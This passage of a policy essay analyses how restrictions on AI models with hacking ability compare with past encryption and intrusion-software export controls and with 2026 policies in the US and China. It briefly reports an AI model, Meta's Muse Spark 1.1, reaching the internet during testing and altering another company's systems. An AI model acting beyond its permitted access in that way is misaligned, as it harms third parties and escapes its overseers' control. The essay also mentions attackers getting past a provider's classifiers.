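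Users with more computing power keep an advantage even after everyone can afford to run the model, because they can let it work longer. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the length of task the best models could complete from about two hours to about 14. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that sevenfold increase equals roughly 13 months of progress. None of the models AISI tested finished the 32-step network attack on fewer than 30 million tokens.

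Rivals could also use more tokens to catch up. One older model in AISI's tests went from 40-minute to four-hour tasks with 20 times the tokens. If its model improves in the same way, a rival six months behind could make up the 2.4-fold difference with a little over four times as many tokens. The leader could use more tokens too and restore its relative lead. But the rival only has to reach the level a particular attack requires, so using more tokens can shorten the time during which only the leader can carry out that attack. Extra tokens help most on tasks where a model can check its own progress, for example by testing an exploit.

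Pilz and colleagues think that defenders with large budgets could keep a substantial advantage over attackers with equally good models, because they can afford the computing power to run many copies at once. However, defenders have to search all the software they depend on, while attackers can put all their resources into one program. Palo Alto Networks could afford about a million dollars to search its own code with Mythos, but most hospitals could not, nor could the volunteers who write much of the software that hospitals use.

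### Flaws that nobody else can use

American intelligence agencies have long relied on having some software flaws to themselves. When they find a flaw in software that Americans also use, they can tell its maker or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. Under the "nobody but us" (NOBUS) doctrine, keeping it secret is acceptable if no other country is likely to find or use it. In 2013, former NSA director Michael Hayden gave the example of an encryption weakness that only someone with acres of supercomputers could exploit.

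In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey and Michael Daniel write that the United States was one of the earliest and most prolific users of zero-days. Some were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to report them to the software's makers. The government decides which ones to keep secret through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies weigh a flaw's intelligence value against the danger of leaving it unpatched. Healey and Daniel argue that this process must change because of the coming flood of flaws found by AI.

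The doctrine is harder to defend when rivals' models search the same code. RAND estimated in 2017, when people did most of the searching, that outsiders would find about 6% of a secret collection of flaws in a year. At that rate, they would take about 11 years to find half of it. If AI raised the rate to 30%, a number chosen only for illustration, they would take just under two. Nobody has published a current rate for flaws that governments keep secret. People who report flaws increasingly find the same ones, but that may not be true of the flaws governments hold. Even so, an agency would be unwise to rely on a figure from 2017.

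A hint may now be enough to reveal a secret flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit before the public patch came out "just by knowing roughly what it was about". An intelligence agency that uses a flaw may leave similar hints in its target's records. A rival could give those records to a model and find the flaw much sooner than it would without them.

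Software makers threaten the collection too. The cryptographer Matthew Green argues that if technology companies continuously use AI to find and repair flaws in their products, governments may run short of flaws to exploit (Ofonagoro, 2026, *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*). A repaired flaw is useless to everybody, so the agency loses its advantage without any rival gaining it.

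Some exclusive flaws would last longer. If a weakness works only for someone who holds a secret key, a rival with a better model can find the weakness but cannot guess a long random key, so it would have to steal the key or find another way in. Lohn lists the inability to guess such keys among the hard limits that even an extremely advanced AI would face. The advantage in Hayden's example is less secure, because falling costs eventually bring the necessary computing power within reach of other countries.

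A relative lead would let an agency replace the flaws it loses, because a newer model can find flaws that rivals' models still miss. But each replacement would be exclusive for only about as long as the rivals lag. If they are six months behind and a patch takes three months to write and install, the agency would have to report a new flaw within about three months of finding it to protect Americans in time.

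## What controls on encryption and hacking tools achieved

Governments were trying to limit the spread of powerful software long before Mythos. In the 1990s, American officials restricted encryption to delay its spread, and to some extent they succeeded. TechCrunch, among others, nevertheless claimed in June 2026 that such controls have never worked. Weeraman (2026) supports that claim in *Because We Can* by arguing that strong encryption was already available abroad, so the American limits restricted only American vendors and their foreign customers.

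### American limits on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try. For decades the United States classed encryption products as munitions, and a company usually needed a State Department licence to sell one abroad. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) says these controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies built. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would gradually lose the ability to listen in.

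*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes a 1992 deal that gave quick export approval to certain products with keys of no more than 40 bits. In January 1996, an MIT student found a 40-bit key in eight days with a single $83,000 computer, which could have tried all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible keys in 15 days. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key would take about 2,750 years. Even 40-bit encryption could have hampered the NSA if many people had used it, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select which messages to record.

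The government had two lists of controlled goods, and they worked much like the two rules in the dispute over Fable 5. The State Department could bar the export of anything on its munitions list even if the buyer could easily get an equivalent elsewhere, which amounts to a capability-based trigger. The Commerce Department's list covered goods with both civilian and military uses, and officials had to consider whether foreign companies already sold an equivalent, which is closer to an incremental test.

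### How strong encryption spread anyway

In the early 1990s Philip Zimmermann, a programmer new to cryptography, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. It soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, then dropped the case without explanation. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government had not tried to stop it. Officials had ruled in 1994 that a textbook containing complete encryption programs could be exported without a licence, but a diskette with the same programs could not.

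Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in the mid-1990s for the right to publish an encryption program online. He won in the district court and again on appeal in 1999. The appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules first and the case lapsed without a final ruling. The government also avoided a final ruling in Legion LegalTech's 2026 suit by changing its policy.

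Companies also found legal ways around the controls. An American firm could sell a product without encryption to a foreign partner, which then added the encryption and resold it. A survey had identified 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, including American ones.

| Date | Change in the American rules |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Quick approval for some products with 40-bit keys |
| 1996 | Most encryption moves from the State Department to Commerce |
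| 1997 | Companies may export 56-bit products if they promise to develop a way to recover users' keys |
| September 1998 | Freer export of 56-bit products |
| January 2000 | Key length largely stops mattering, and most widely sold products need only a one-time review |
| July 2000 | No licences needed for the European Union and several other countries |

Diffie and Landau attribute the retreat partly to the internet, which created a demand for encryption and made software harder to control. Open-source software made control harder still because programmers anywhere could add encryption to it. The government also wanted to buy commercial software with good security, but companies had little reason to make it if they could not sell it abroad.

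### How much delay the controls bought

The National Research Council's panel concluded that the controls had noticeably slowed the use of encryption worldwide. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and few foreign companies built encryption into ordinary products such as office software. People could download separate encryption programs, but these were less convenient, and some were badly designed, such as a British product that accepted one-character keys.

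The controls did much less against the NSA's most capable targets, because major powers designed their own encryption and some of it was practically unbreakable. The panel also could not tell how much of the delay abroad came from the controls. Few Americans used encryption either, although they could legally buy any kind, so many foreigners may not have been interested in it.

Diffie and Landau write that the policy succeeded for 40 of its 50 years. They opposed the controls and worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in exports, so they had little reason to exaggerate its success. However, encryption was easier to control in the early decades because it was almost entirely a military technology. Once businesses needed encryption, the policy collapsed in less than ten years.

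Export controls did delay the spread of strong encryption, so the claim that such controls have never worked is too strong. American companies could not freely export strong encryption until 2000, more than 20 years after researchers had published the main methods. But the delay mostly affected people who used whatever encryption came with their software. Someone planning to break into a company is more likely to look for a better tool. A similar restriction on AI would probably hinder casual attackers most and states least.

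### Weak encryption that outlasted the rules

The panel could estimate only that the controls affected a market worth between a few hundred million and tens of billions of dollars a year. It found that foreign companies had not yet filled the gap in 1996, though the controls may have encouraged foreign alternatives later. William Reinsch, the former export-control official, includes encryption in his CSIS column among the technologies where strict American controls had that effect.

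Americans got weaker encryption too, because companies did not want to make and support two versions of their products. Netscape offered a web browser with strong encryption in shops, but most Americans used the download, which had weak encryption. In the late 1990s, 95% of encrypted web connections were limited to 512-bit keys for RSA, a common encryption method, according to Bernstein on the cr.yp.to blog (2024). Keys of that length were weak because RSA needs much longer keys than the methods described above.

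Many web servers still accepted this "export-grade" encryption 15 years after the rules changed, so that old browsers could connect. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who intercepted a connection could use a bug in the browser to make it accept the weak encryption, then break the key and read or alter the traffic. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) found that 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates were at risk on the day of the announcement. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers broke the export-grade key on the NSA's own website for about $100. They could then insert content into the site but could not access the agency's network.

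Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) described a related attack called Logjam. It exploited a flaw in the rules that browsers and servers follow to agree on a key, and 8.4% of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable. Most of these sites used one of two 512-bit prime numbers. According to a later version of the paper, after a week of computing for each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

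*A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) points out that engineers drafted the relevant security protocol while Bernstein's case was under way, and that FREAK would not have existed if the government had already lifted the export rules. Browser bugs and administrators who left the old settings on were also to blame. The number of vulnerable servers does not show how many attacks took place. Still, the government could repeal the rules far more quickly than it could remove the weak encryption from other people's software.

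A restriction on a hosted AI model is less likely to leave this kind of damage behind. If Anthropic decides that a classifier blocks too much, it can change the classifier on its own servers, and customers don't have to install an update.

### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among several dozen countries on which weapons and sensitive technologies to control. Each member applies the common list under its own laws and makes its own licensing decisions. In December 2013 the members added to the list tools for making, delivering and operating "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's instructions. They were mainly concerned about companies selling spyware to repressive governments.

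The new controls also covered the technical knowledge needed to develop such software. A researcher who reports a flaw to a foreign software maker may have to explain how to exploit it, and a spyware developer could use the same explanation. Katie Moussouris, who spent years renegotiating the controls as a member of the American technical expert group, writes for Luta Security that they accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. A defender might have had to wait for a licence before sharing details with a colleague abroad. In 2015 HP pulled out of a hacking contest in Japan because of legal uncertainty. The United States proposed its own version of the rule that year but shelved it after heavy criticism. In 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response.

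The spyware trade continued throughout. Documents stolen from the Italian company Hacking Team in 2015 showed that it had sold to governments with poor human rights records. The Israeli company NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists and political opponents. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it controls similar exports and licensed NSO's sales.

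A licensing system stops only the sales that a government is willing to refuse, so these sales do not show that export controls cannot stop spyware. Nobody has good figures on how many sales the 2013 controls prevented or how long they delayed others, so it is impossible to say how much they slowed the spread of spyware. Moussouris argues that restricting AI models will likewise hurt defenders while "doing nothing to impede attackers". The Wassenaar case is good evidence that controls hurt defenders, but it does not establish that they do nothing to impede attackers.

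The exemptions would also be hard to apply to AI because they depend on why someone is sharing information, and a model's provider can't tell from a request to fix some code what the user will do with the answer. But a provider can check who its customers are and watch how they use the model over time, which export officials cannot do for every email between security researchers.

### EternalBlue

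The NSA kept an exploit called EternalBlue to itself, reportedly for more than five years. It used a flaw in Windows file sharing to let an attacker take over a machine across a network without its user clicking on anything. The NSA relied on secrecy rather than an export rule, as the "nobody but us" doctrine would suggest. This gave the agency years of use, but it left Windows users unprotected during that time if anyone else found the flaw.

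Microsoft patched the Windows flaw used by the EternalBlue exploit on 14 March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April. On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of National Health Service trusts in England. The NotPetya attack followed on 27 June, and the White House later put its damage at more than $10 billion.

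Nobody could recall EternalBlue once the Shadow Brokers had published it, as the irreversibility view would predict. Microsoft's patch made the exploit useless against patched machines, but people had only 59 days to install it before WannaCry and 105 before NotPetya. At the invented repair rate used earlier, 20% of the remaining machines a month, about 65% of the vulnerable machines would still have been exposed when WannaCry began and 46% when NotPetya did. Microsoft did not offer the patch to the general public for some old versions of Windows, such as XP, until WannaCry was already spreading. NotPetya could also steal passwords from an infected machine and use them to get into patched ones, so even a company that had patched most of its computers was at risk.

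Once Microsoft had released the patch, a skilled attacker could have worked out an exploit from it. Yet no comparable worm appeared in the month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, and two appeared within 11 weeks afterwards. This fits poorly with a simple version of the incremental-risk view, which would suggest that publishing the exploit added little risk. It is only one case, but it suggests that a finished tool can add a good deal of risk even when the underlying flaw is no longer secret.

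EternalBlue is more like a leaked finding than a leaked model. It exploited one flaw in one company's software, so one patch could defeat it, whereas someone with a model's weights can keep looking for new flaws. Attackers can also now use open-weight models to turn published fixes into working attacks, which may take them less time than before, so defenders cannot count on a month between a patch and an exploit.

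### Code that anyone can write and models that few can train

Encryption was especially hard to control because a programmer could write it from a published description. Weeraman owns a T-shirt with the complete source code of one encryption program printed on the back. No one can reproduce a frontier AI model from a published description alone, because training one takes a large supply of advanced chips, which governments can track and restrict much more easily than source code.

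In *AI Export Controls* (2025), Cremean argues that even chip controls bring limited benefits and could be counterproductive overall. She expects many controls on AI software to be ineffective. She notes that the 2018 export law requires officials to consider what foreign countries are developing, how a control would affect American development, and whether it would limit the technology's spread abroad. Her doubts about software seem well founded for open-weight models. Her view of hardware may be too pessimistic, at least in the short term, since the November 2026 limits on Chinese companies' computing power abroad have reportedly contributed to delays in new models.

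The difference between AI and encryption largely disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights. The National Research Council warned in 1996 that a single copy of an encryption program taken abroad could be copied perfectly without limit, and the same is true of weights. American companies also have less control of the AI market than they had of the encryption market in 1996, when foreign vendors had not filled the gap left by export controls. Chinese companies now publish most of the strongest open-weight models. This helps explain why a control that delayed the spread of encryption by years might delay the spread of AI by only months.

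Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the reversal of the June order showed how hard the order was to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Their availability may have contributed to the reversal, but Lutnick lifted the order after Anthropic had added safeguards and made commitments, so the reversal alone does not show that the control was unworkable.

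Hosted access also gives a provider a kind of control that nobody had over PGP. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged undisclosed weaknesses in widely used encryption. Within days, Anthropic barred customers from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking such encryption. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) reports that the new safeguards applied even to customers Anthropic had vetted for security work. The company expected them to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model, but said they might block some legitimate mathematics.

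Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, fears that limits like Anthropic's could give the NSA the power over academic research that the agency has sought for half a century. Around 1980, the NSA hoped for legal restraints on publishing cryptography research, but it got only a voluntary system for submitting papers for comment. Anthropic imposed its limits without a new law or court approval, and they took effect for all its customers at once. The limits may still delay legitimate research, but they cannot stop a determined codebreaker who has a good enough open-weight model.

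## What each view implies for policy

After June 2026, governments and developers tried reviews before release, limits on who could use a model, new export controls in China and a deliberate delay in training. The incremental-risk and irreversibility views lead to the same policy more often than the dispute over Fable 5 suggests. Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts, above all how soon attackers will get an equally good model.

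### Testing and licensing before release

On the incremental-risk view, officials should hold back a new model only if it helps attackers much more than the models they can already use, and should allow its release once those models catch up. On the irreversibility view, officials should test a model before its release and can hold it back without proof that it adds to what attackers can already do. But they have less reason to hold back a hosted model, because its provider can withdraw it.

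People on both sides can accept a short test before release. In the earlier example of waiting, a month of testing was worthwhile if rivals were at least two months behind, and AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind. The advice would change if the tests missed most dangerous models, or if officials would approve the model regardless of the results.

The United States has a voluntary version of this policy, under Trump's June executive order. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wrote in August that the public knew little about the programme (*US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy, 2026). He called it "voluntary in name only" because a company that refused to cooperate risked export controls or some other penalty.

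The restrictions affected OpenAI as well as Anthropic. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 began with a limited release and that the administration had extended its restrictions to that model by 1 July. If officials treat both companies alike, neither can justify a release by pointing to the other's model. But without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat them alike.

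Congress could replace this arrangement with a law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals: Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None had passed by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

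The MONITOR Act is closest to a capability-based trigger, since every advanced model would need approval. A regulator could still apply an incremental test when deciding whether to approve a model. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. If the lags measured so far hold, open-weight models would match the best closed models of December 2026 about a year before the Act's main provisions took effect. A permanent regulator could still be useful for later models, but it would come too late for the current ones.

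Anthropic might welcome such a law. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that, days before the June order, Dario Amodei published an essay that endorsed binding tests before release, including a government power to block unsafe models.

### Open weights

The voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes this partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new industry group, the Little Tech Association. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to a Lawfare essay. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded in July with a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

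On the irreversibility view, officials have their priorities backwards when they review hosted models, which a provider can withdraw, but exempt models that nobody can recall.

Open-weight models could add a lot of risk even if they are months behind the best closed ones, although a supporter of the incremental-risk view might cite that lag to defend the exclusion. The added risk depends on what attackers can actually use. Few criminals had access to Mythos 5, and anyone who misused Fable 5 had to get past its classifiers while Anthropic was watching. Five months after Mythos 5, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro gave everyone roughly the same ability to attack networks, with no provider watching.

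The incremental-risk view supports reviewing any open-weight model that would be stronger than every model attackers can already download, but it gives little reason to review a weaker one.

During security testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in the exclusion, which would exempt that version from the same tests because anyone will be able to download it.

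A review achieves little if a developer can still publish a model that fails it. MacCarthy would ban such models, and he thinks a ban could work better than critics expect. People usually get weights from a site such as Hugging Face, or run the model on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law reaches these companies. This argument is more persuasive for very large models, which few people can run at home. MacCarthy accepts that the law cannot easily reach foreign data centres and customers, so he also wants cooperation with China. He would let a model into the American market only if its developer followed American safety rules, which would give China a reason to cooperate.

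Opponents of restrictions have good arguments against a general ban. A Just Security essay argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably could not slow China and would move users to Chinese models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that a mix of open and closed models helps defensive tools spread. For example, Hugging Face's response team used an open-weight model when hosted ones refused to help. These arguments are weaker against a short test of the few models that would set a new record for hacking.

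An American licensing rule for model weights might also be challenged in court, as the encryption rules were in the 1990s. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. At the average pace of progress between the two models, which came out 99 days apart, it could make up the loss in a little over two weeks. This estimate is rough because test scores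 don't rise steadily.

The filtered model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks. A model that is good at programming and long tasks can probably work out much of an attack without having read about attacks. However, every downloaded copy is the weaker version, whereas Anthropic's classifiers protect only the copy that Anthropic runs. A skilled user could train the missing material back in, but that takes more effort than rewording a request. Both views support this kind of filtering as long as defenders don't lose too much, and a developer has to do it before publishing the weights.

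### China's Announcement No. 48

Much of the case against restricting American models depends on Chinese companies soon publishing equally good ones, but in October 2026 the Chinese government showed that it might not always let them.

In Announcement No. 48, issued on 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. Companies need a licence to export a restricted technology. A ministry spokesperson explained the draft in an interview published by CCTV News (2026), and Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) translates the thresholds from its annex.

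| Technology or activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Prohibited |
| Large models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service | Prohibited |
| AI that helps find vulnerabilities | Restricted |
| Models trained with at least 10^26 operations, with at least two trillion parameters, or in the global top ten on public tests | Restricted |
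| Publishing restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Technology already public through open source or research papers | Outside the controls |
| Access to a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls on model exports |

The list was open for public comment until 15 November, and Token Runner found no final version when it checked on 28 October. Since the day of the announcement, however, companies have had to register before they transfer a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. They must say who will receive the technology, where and for what purpose. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and registering does not give them a licence.

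Unlike Lutnick's order, the draft leaves hosted access unrestricted, as the irreversibility argument would suggest. But it also makes publishing weights one of the easiest exports to approve, although publishing weights is the hardest to reverse. CCTV News quotes the spokesperson as saying that in most cases companies could export as soon as they had declared the export.

The limits on computing and parameters apply regardless of what rivals have, so they work like a capability-based trigger. However, a model's size is only a rough guide to what it can do. The top-ten rule is closer to an incremental test, because a model drops out of the top ten as others overtake it. The ministry also promised to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced.

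Rong (2026), in the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, names three models with more than two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. Copies already published would be exempt, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exemption would not cover it. The ministry itself named no models.

The ministry warned that non-state groups could use AI to attack critical infrastructure, but preventing misuse was not the only motive. Rong also traces the policy to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese regulators ordered the parties to cancel the sale. A government worried about losing valuable companies might restrict transfers of ownership while allowing downloads that bring Chinese models more users.

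### Whether Chinese models will stay downloadable

Two weeks before the announcement, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, forecast in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026) that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. The government had been considering limits for some time. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), Reuters reported in July that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. The strictest option was barring public releases.

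Companies have commercial reasons to close their models too. Takshashila's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier open-weight model at around $200 million and notes that giving the model away makes it hard to earn this back. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* doubts that the government would spend the billions needed to subsidise open models.

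However, open models also bring China influence. In The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that open models have too many political advantages for the Communist Party to drop them. President Xi Jinping called for openness in a July speech, but his next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concluded in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that China had not yet decided how to balance openness with control.

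Events since the announcement are evidence against an early closure. On 23 October MiniMax said it had completed registration for publishing and licensing several recent and forthcoming models, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said DeepSeek had done so too. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 19 days after the announcement. Catherine Thorbecke's account in The Straits Times, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), fits these facts best. It describes Beijing as making clear that it can shut off the supply, though it is not doing so now.

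The ban on AI that generates malicious code could matter more than the size limits, because automatic licences would not help a company export something prohibited. Many general models can write an exploit, so officials could block the release of even a small one by classifying it as malicious-code technology. They could not undo earlier releases. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that anyone could download Z.AI's GLM-5.3 when the ministries made their proposal, and the draft exempts technology that is already public.

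If China stops publishing its best models, the catch-up lag will depend on the attacker. Chinese companies would still have their models, and the Chinese government may be able to use them, so the lag for Chinese state hackers would hardly change. Criminals who rely on downloads would have to wait for someone else to publish an equally capable model.

Amazon's Ergo was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in general ability, which gives a rough idea of how long that might take. If publishers outside China were also three months behind in hacking, the wait for a downloadable model to match one like Mythos 5 would rise from about five months to eight. A restriction that kept the restricted model from criminals would then last 60% longer and provide about 60% more total benefit, if the monthly benefit stayed the same.

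The argument that rivals will soon release the capability publicly is therefore weaker than it looked in June. The forecast is still reasonable, because Chinese companies kept publishing strong models through November. But it depends on Chinese government decisions that American officials do not control, and a single approved release would make the capability public.

### Slowing the frontier

A developer can also slow the arrival of new capabilities by delaying its own research. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models publicly until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days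 before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimates that one company's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities worldwide by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the length of the delay.

Supporters of the incremental-risk view would expect one company's stopping to delay dangerous capabilities only a little, because the others would carry on and the delay would be no longer than the company's lead. Anthropic was not clearly ahead in hacking, given OpenAI's results on AISI's hardest network. The AI Futures Project's estimate covers dangerous capabilities in general, so the figure for hacking alone could differ.

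On the irreversibility view, the delay may be worth more than two or three days. Nobody can take back stolen weights, but a company can resume training whenever it likes, so it gains by improving its security before it has a more dangerous model that could be stolen. The value of the delay therefore depends more on what Anthropic gets done in the six weeks than on the effect on the calendar, and the delay achieves very little if Anthropic finishes no important protection.

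A slowdown by all the leading developers would give defenders more time to repair software and leave less for rivals to copy from the leaders' models. Both views support it if the developers can verify that everyone is taking part. If they can't, a developer that continues in secret could become the only one with a dangerous capability. An agreement among American companies alone would be easier to verify, but it would last only while their lead over Chinese companies was large enough for them to accept it.

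### Whether restrictions speed up rivals

Some critics go further than the incremental-risk view and argue that restrictions help rivals. Graylin, a technology researcher at Stanford, and Rosenwasser, a former chief financial officer of the US intelligence community, write that American efforts to stay ahead by denying rivals access to technology may have made the US lose its lead sooner. If they are right, restrictions reduce the time the US has to use its lead before rivals catch up.

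Graylin and Rosenwasser's most striking evidence is a series of events in June that they say were not a coincidence. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after Lutnick's order and advertised it as a model without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese company, promoted its own model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

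The order may have affected the advertising and perhaps the release dates, but it cannot have made GLM-5.2 better at hacking. Z.AI could not have trained such a model in a day, so the model must have been nearly finished when Lutnick sent his letter. The order also did not take away a product that Chinese companies could openly buy, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China (Fortune, 2026). But companies that were secretly distilling Fable 5 lost access along with everyone else, which would have slowed them down.

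Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of the traffic among its top models in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser were writing less than three weeks after the order, so nearly all of this growth came before it. Price is at least as good an explanation for the growth. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less and are good enough for many routine tasks.

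The chip controls are a better test because Chinese companies have had years to respond to them. Graylin and Rosenwasser are right that the gap narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions, but that doesn't mean the restrictions caused it to narrow, since it might have closed faster without them. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, says Chinese government support played a substantial role in open-weight development, and distillation may have contributed too. *Two Loops* (2026), from USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, calls it an open question whether China preferred its open strategy or adopted it out of necessity.

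Evidence also suggests that the controls slowed Chinese developers. *Two Loops* attributes the remaining American lead partly to an advantage in computing power. Egypt Independent reports that some leading Chinese developers warned that China may have fallen further behind at the frontier, and that experts cited restricted access to advanced chips. The delays reported after the November 2026 limits on data centres abroad fit this account.

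Export controls can plausibly slow a rival now while encouraging it to build the industry that makes future controls less effective. After the US allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government discouraged Chinese labs from buying it, although it was better than the Chinese chips available to them. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the aim was to push demand towards Chinese chips. The government seems to have accepted slower progress for a while so that China would be harder to cut off later.

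Customers may react in a similar way to a sudden shutdown. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) repeats a CNBC warning that the June restrictions could have this effect. Records of customers who left Anthropic in June and stayed away after Fable 5 returned would be better evidence. Any harm to American research from lost revenue would also take much longer to appear than the few months on which the June decision depended.

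The incremental-risk view does not depend on this claim, because a restriction can harm defenders more than it protects them even if it has no effect on rivals.

### The policies compared

The table assumes that the best open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If the lag fell to a few weeks, neither view would give much reason to restrict a hosted model.

| Policy | Incremental-risk view | Irreversibility view | Do both support it? |
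|---|---|---|---|
| Short test before a hosted release | Yes, if testers compare the model with what attackers can already use | Yes, especially if attackers could keep valuable exploits | **Yes** |
| Trusted access for a model with a large cyber lead | Yes, until attackers have an equal model | Yes, while defenders use the time | **Yes** |
| Licence for every model with a sensitive capability | No | Only as a short hold while officials test it | No |
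| Worldwide shutdown over a narrow bypass | No, if other models can do the same | Only if serious harm would outlast a later shutdown | No |
| Test before publishing weights | Yes, for a model better than any that attackers can download | Yes | **Yes, for the strongest models** |
| General ban on open weights | No | No, because many models are harmless or already public | No |
| Removing hacking material before publishing weights | Yes, if defenders lose little | Yes | **Yes** |
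| Limits on rivals' chips and computing power | Yes, if they lengthen the lag | Yes, because they act before the capability exists | **Yes, if the delay outweighs the push to self-sufficiency** |
| Training delay by one developer | Little value | Yes, if the developer uses it to improve security | Partly |
| Verified slowdown by all leading developers | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Faster repair of software | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
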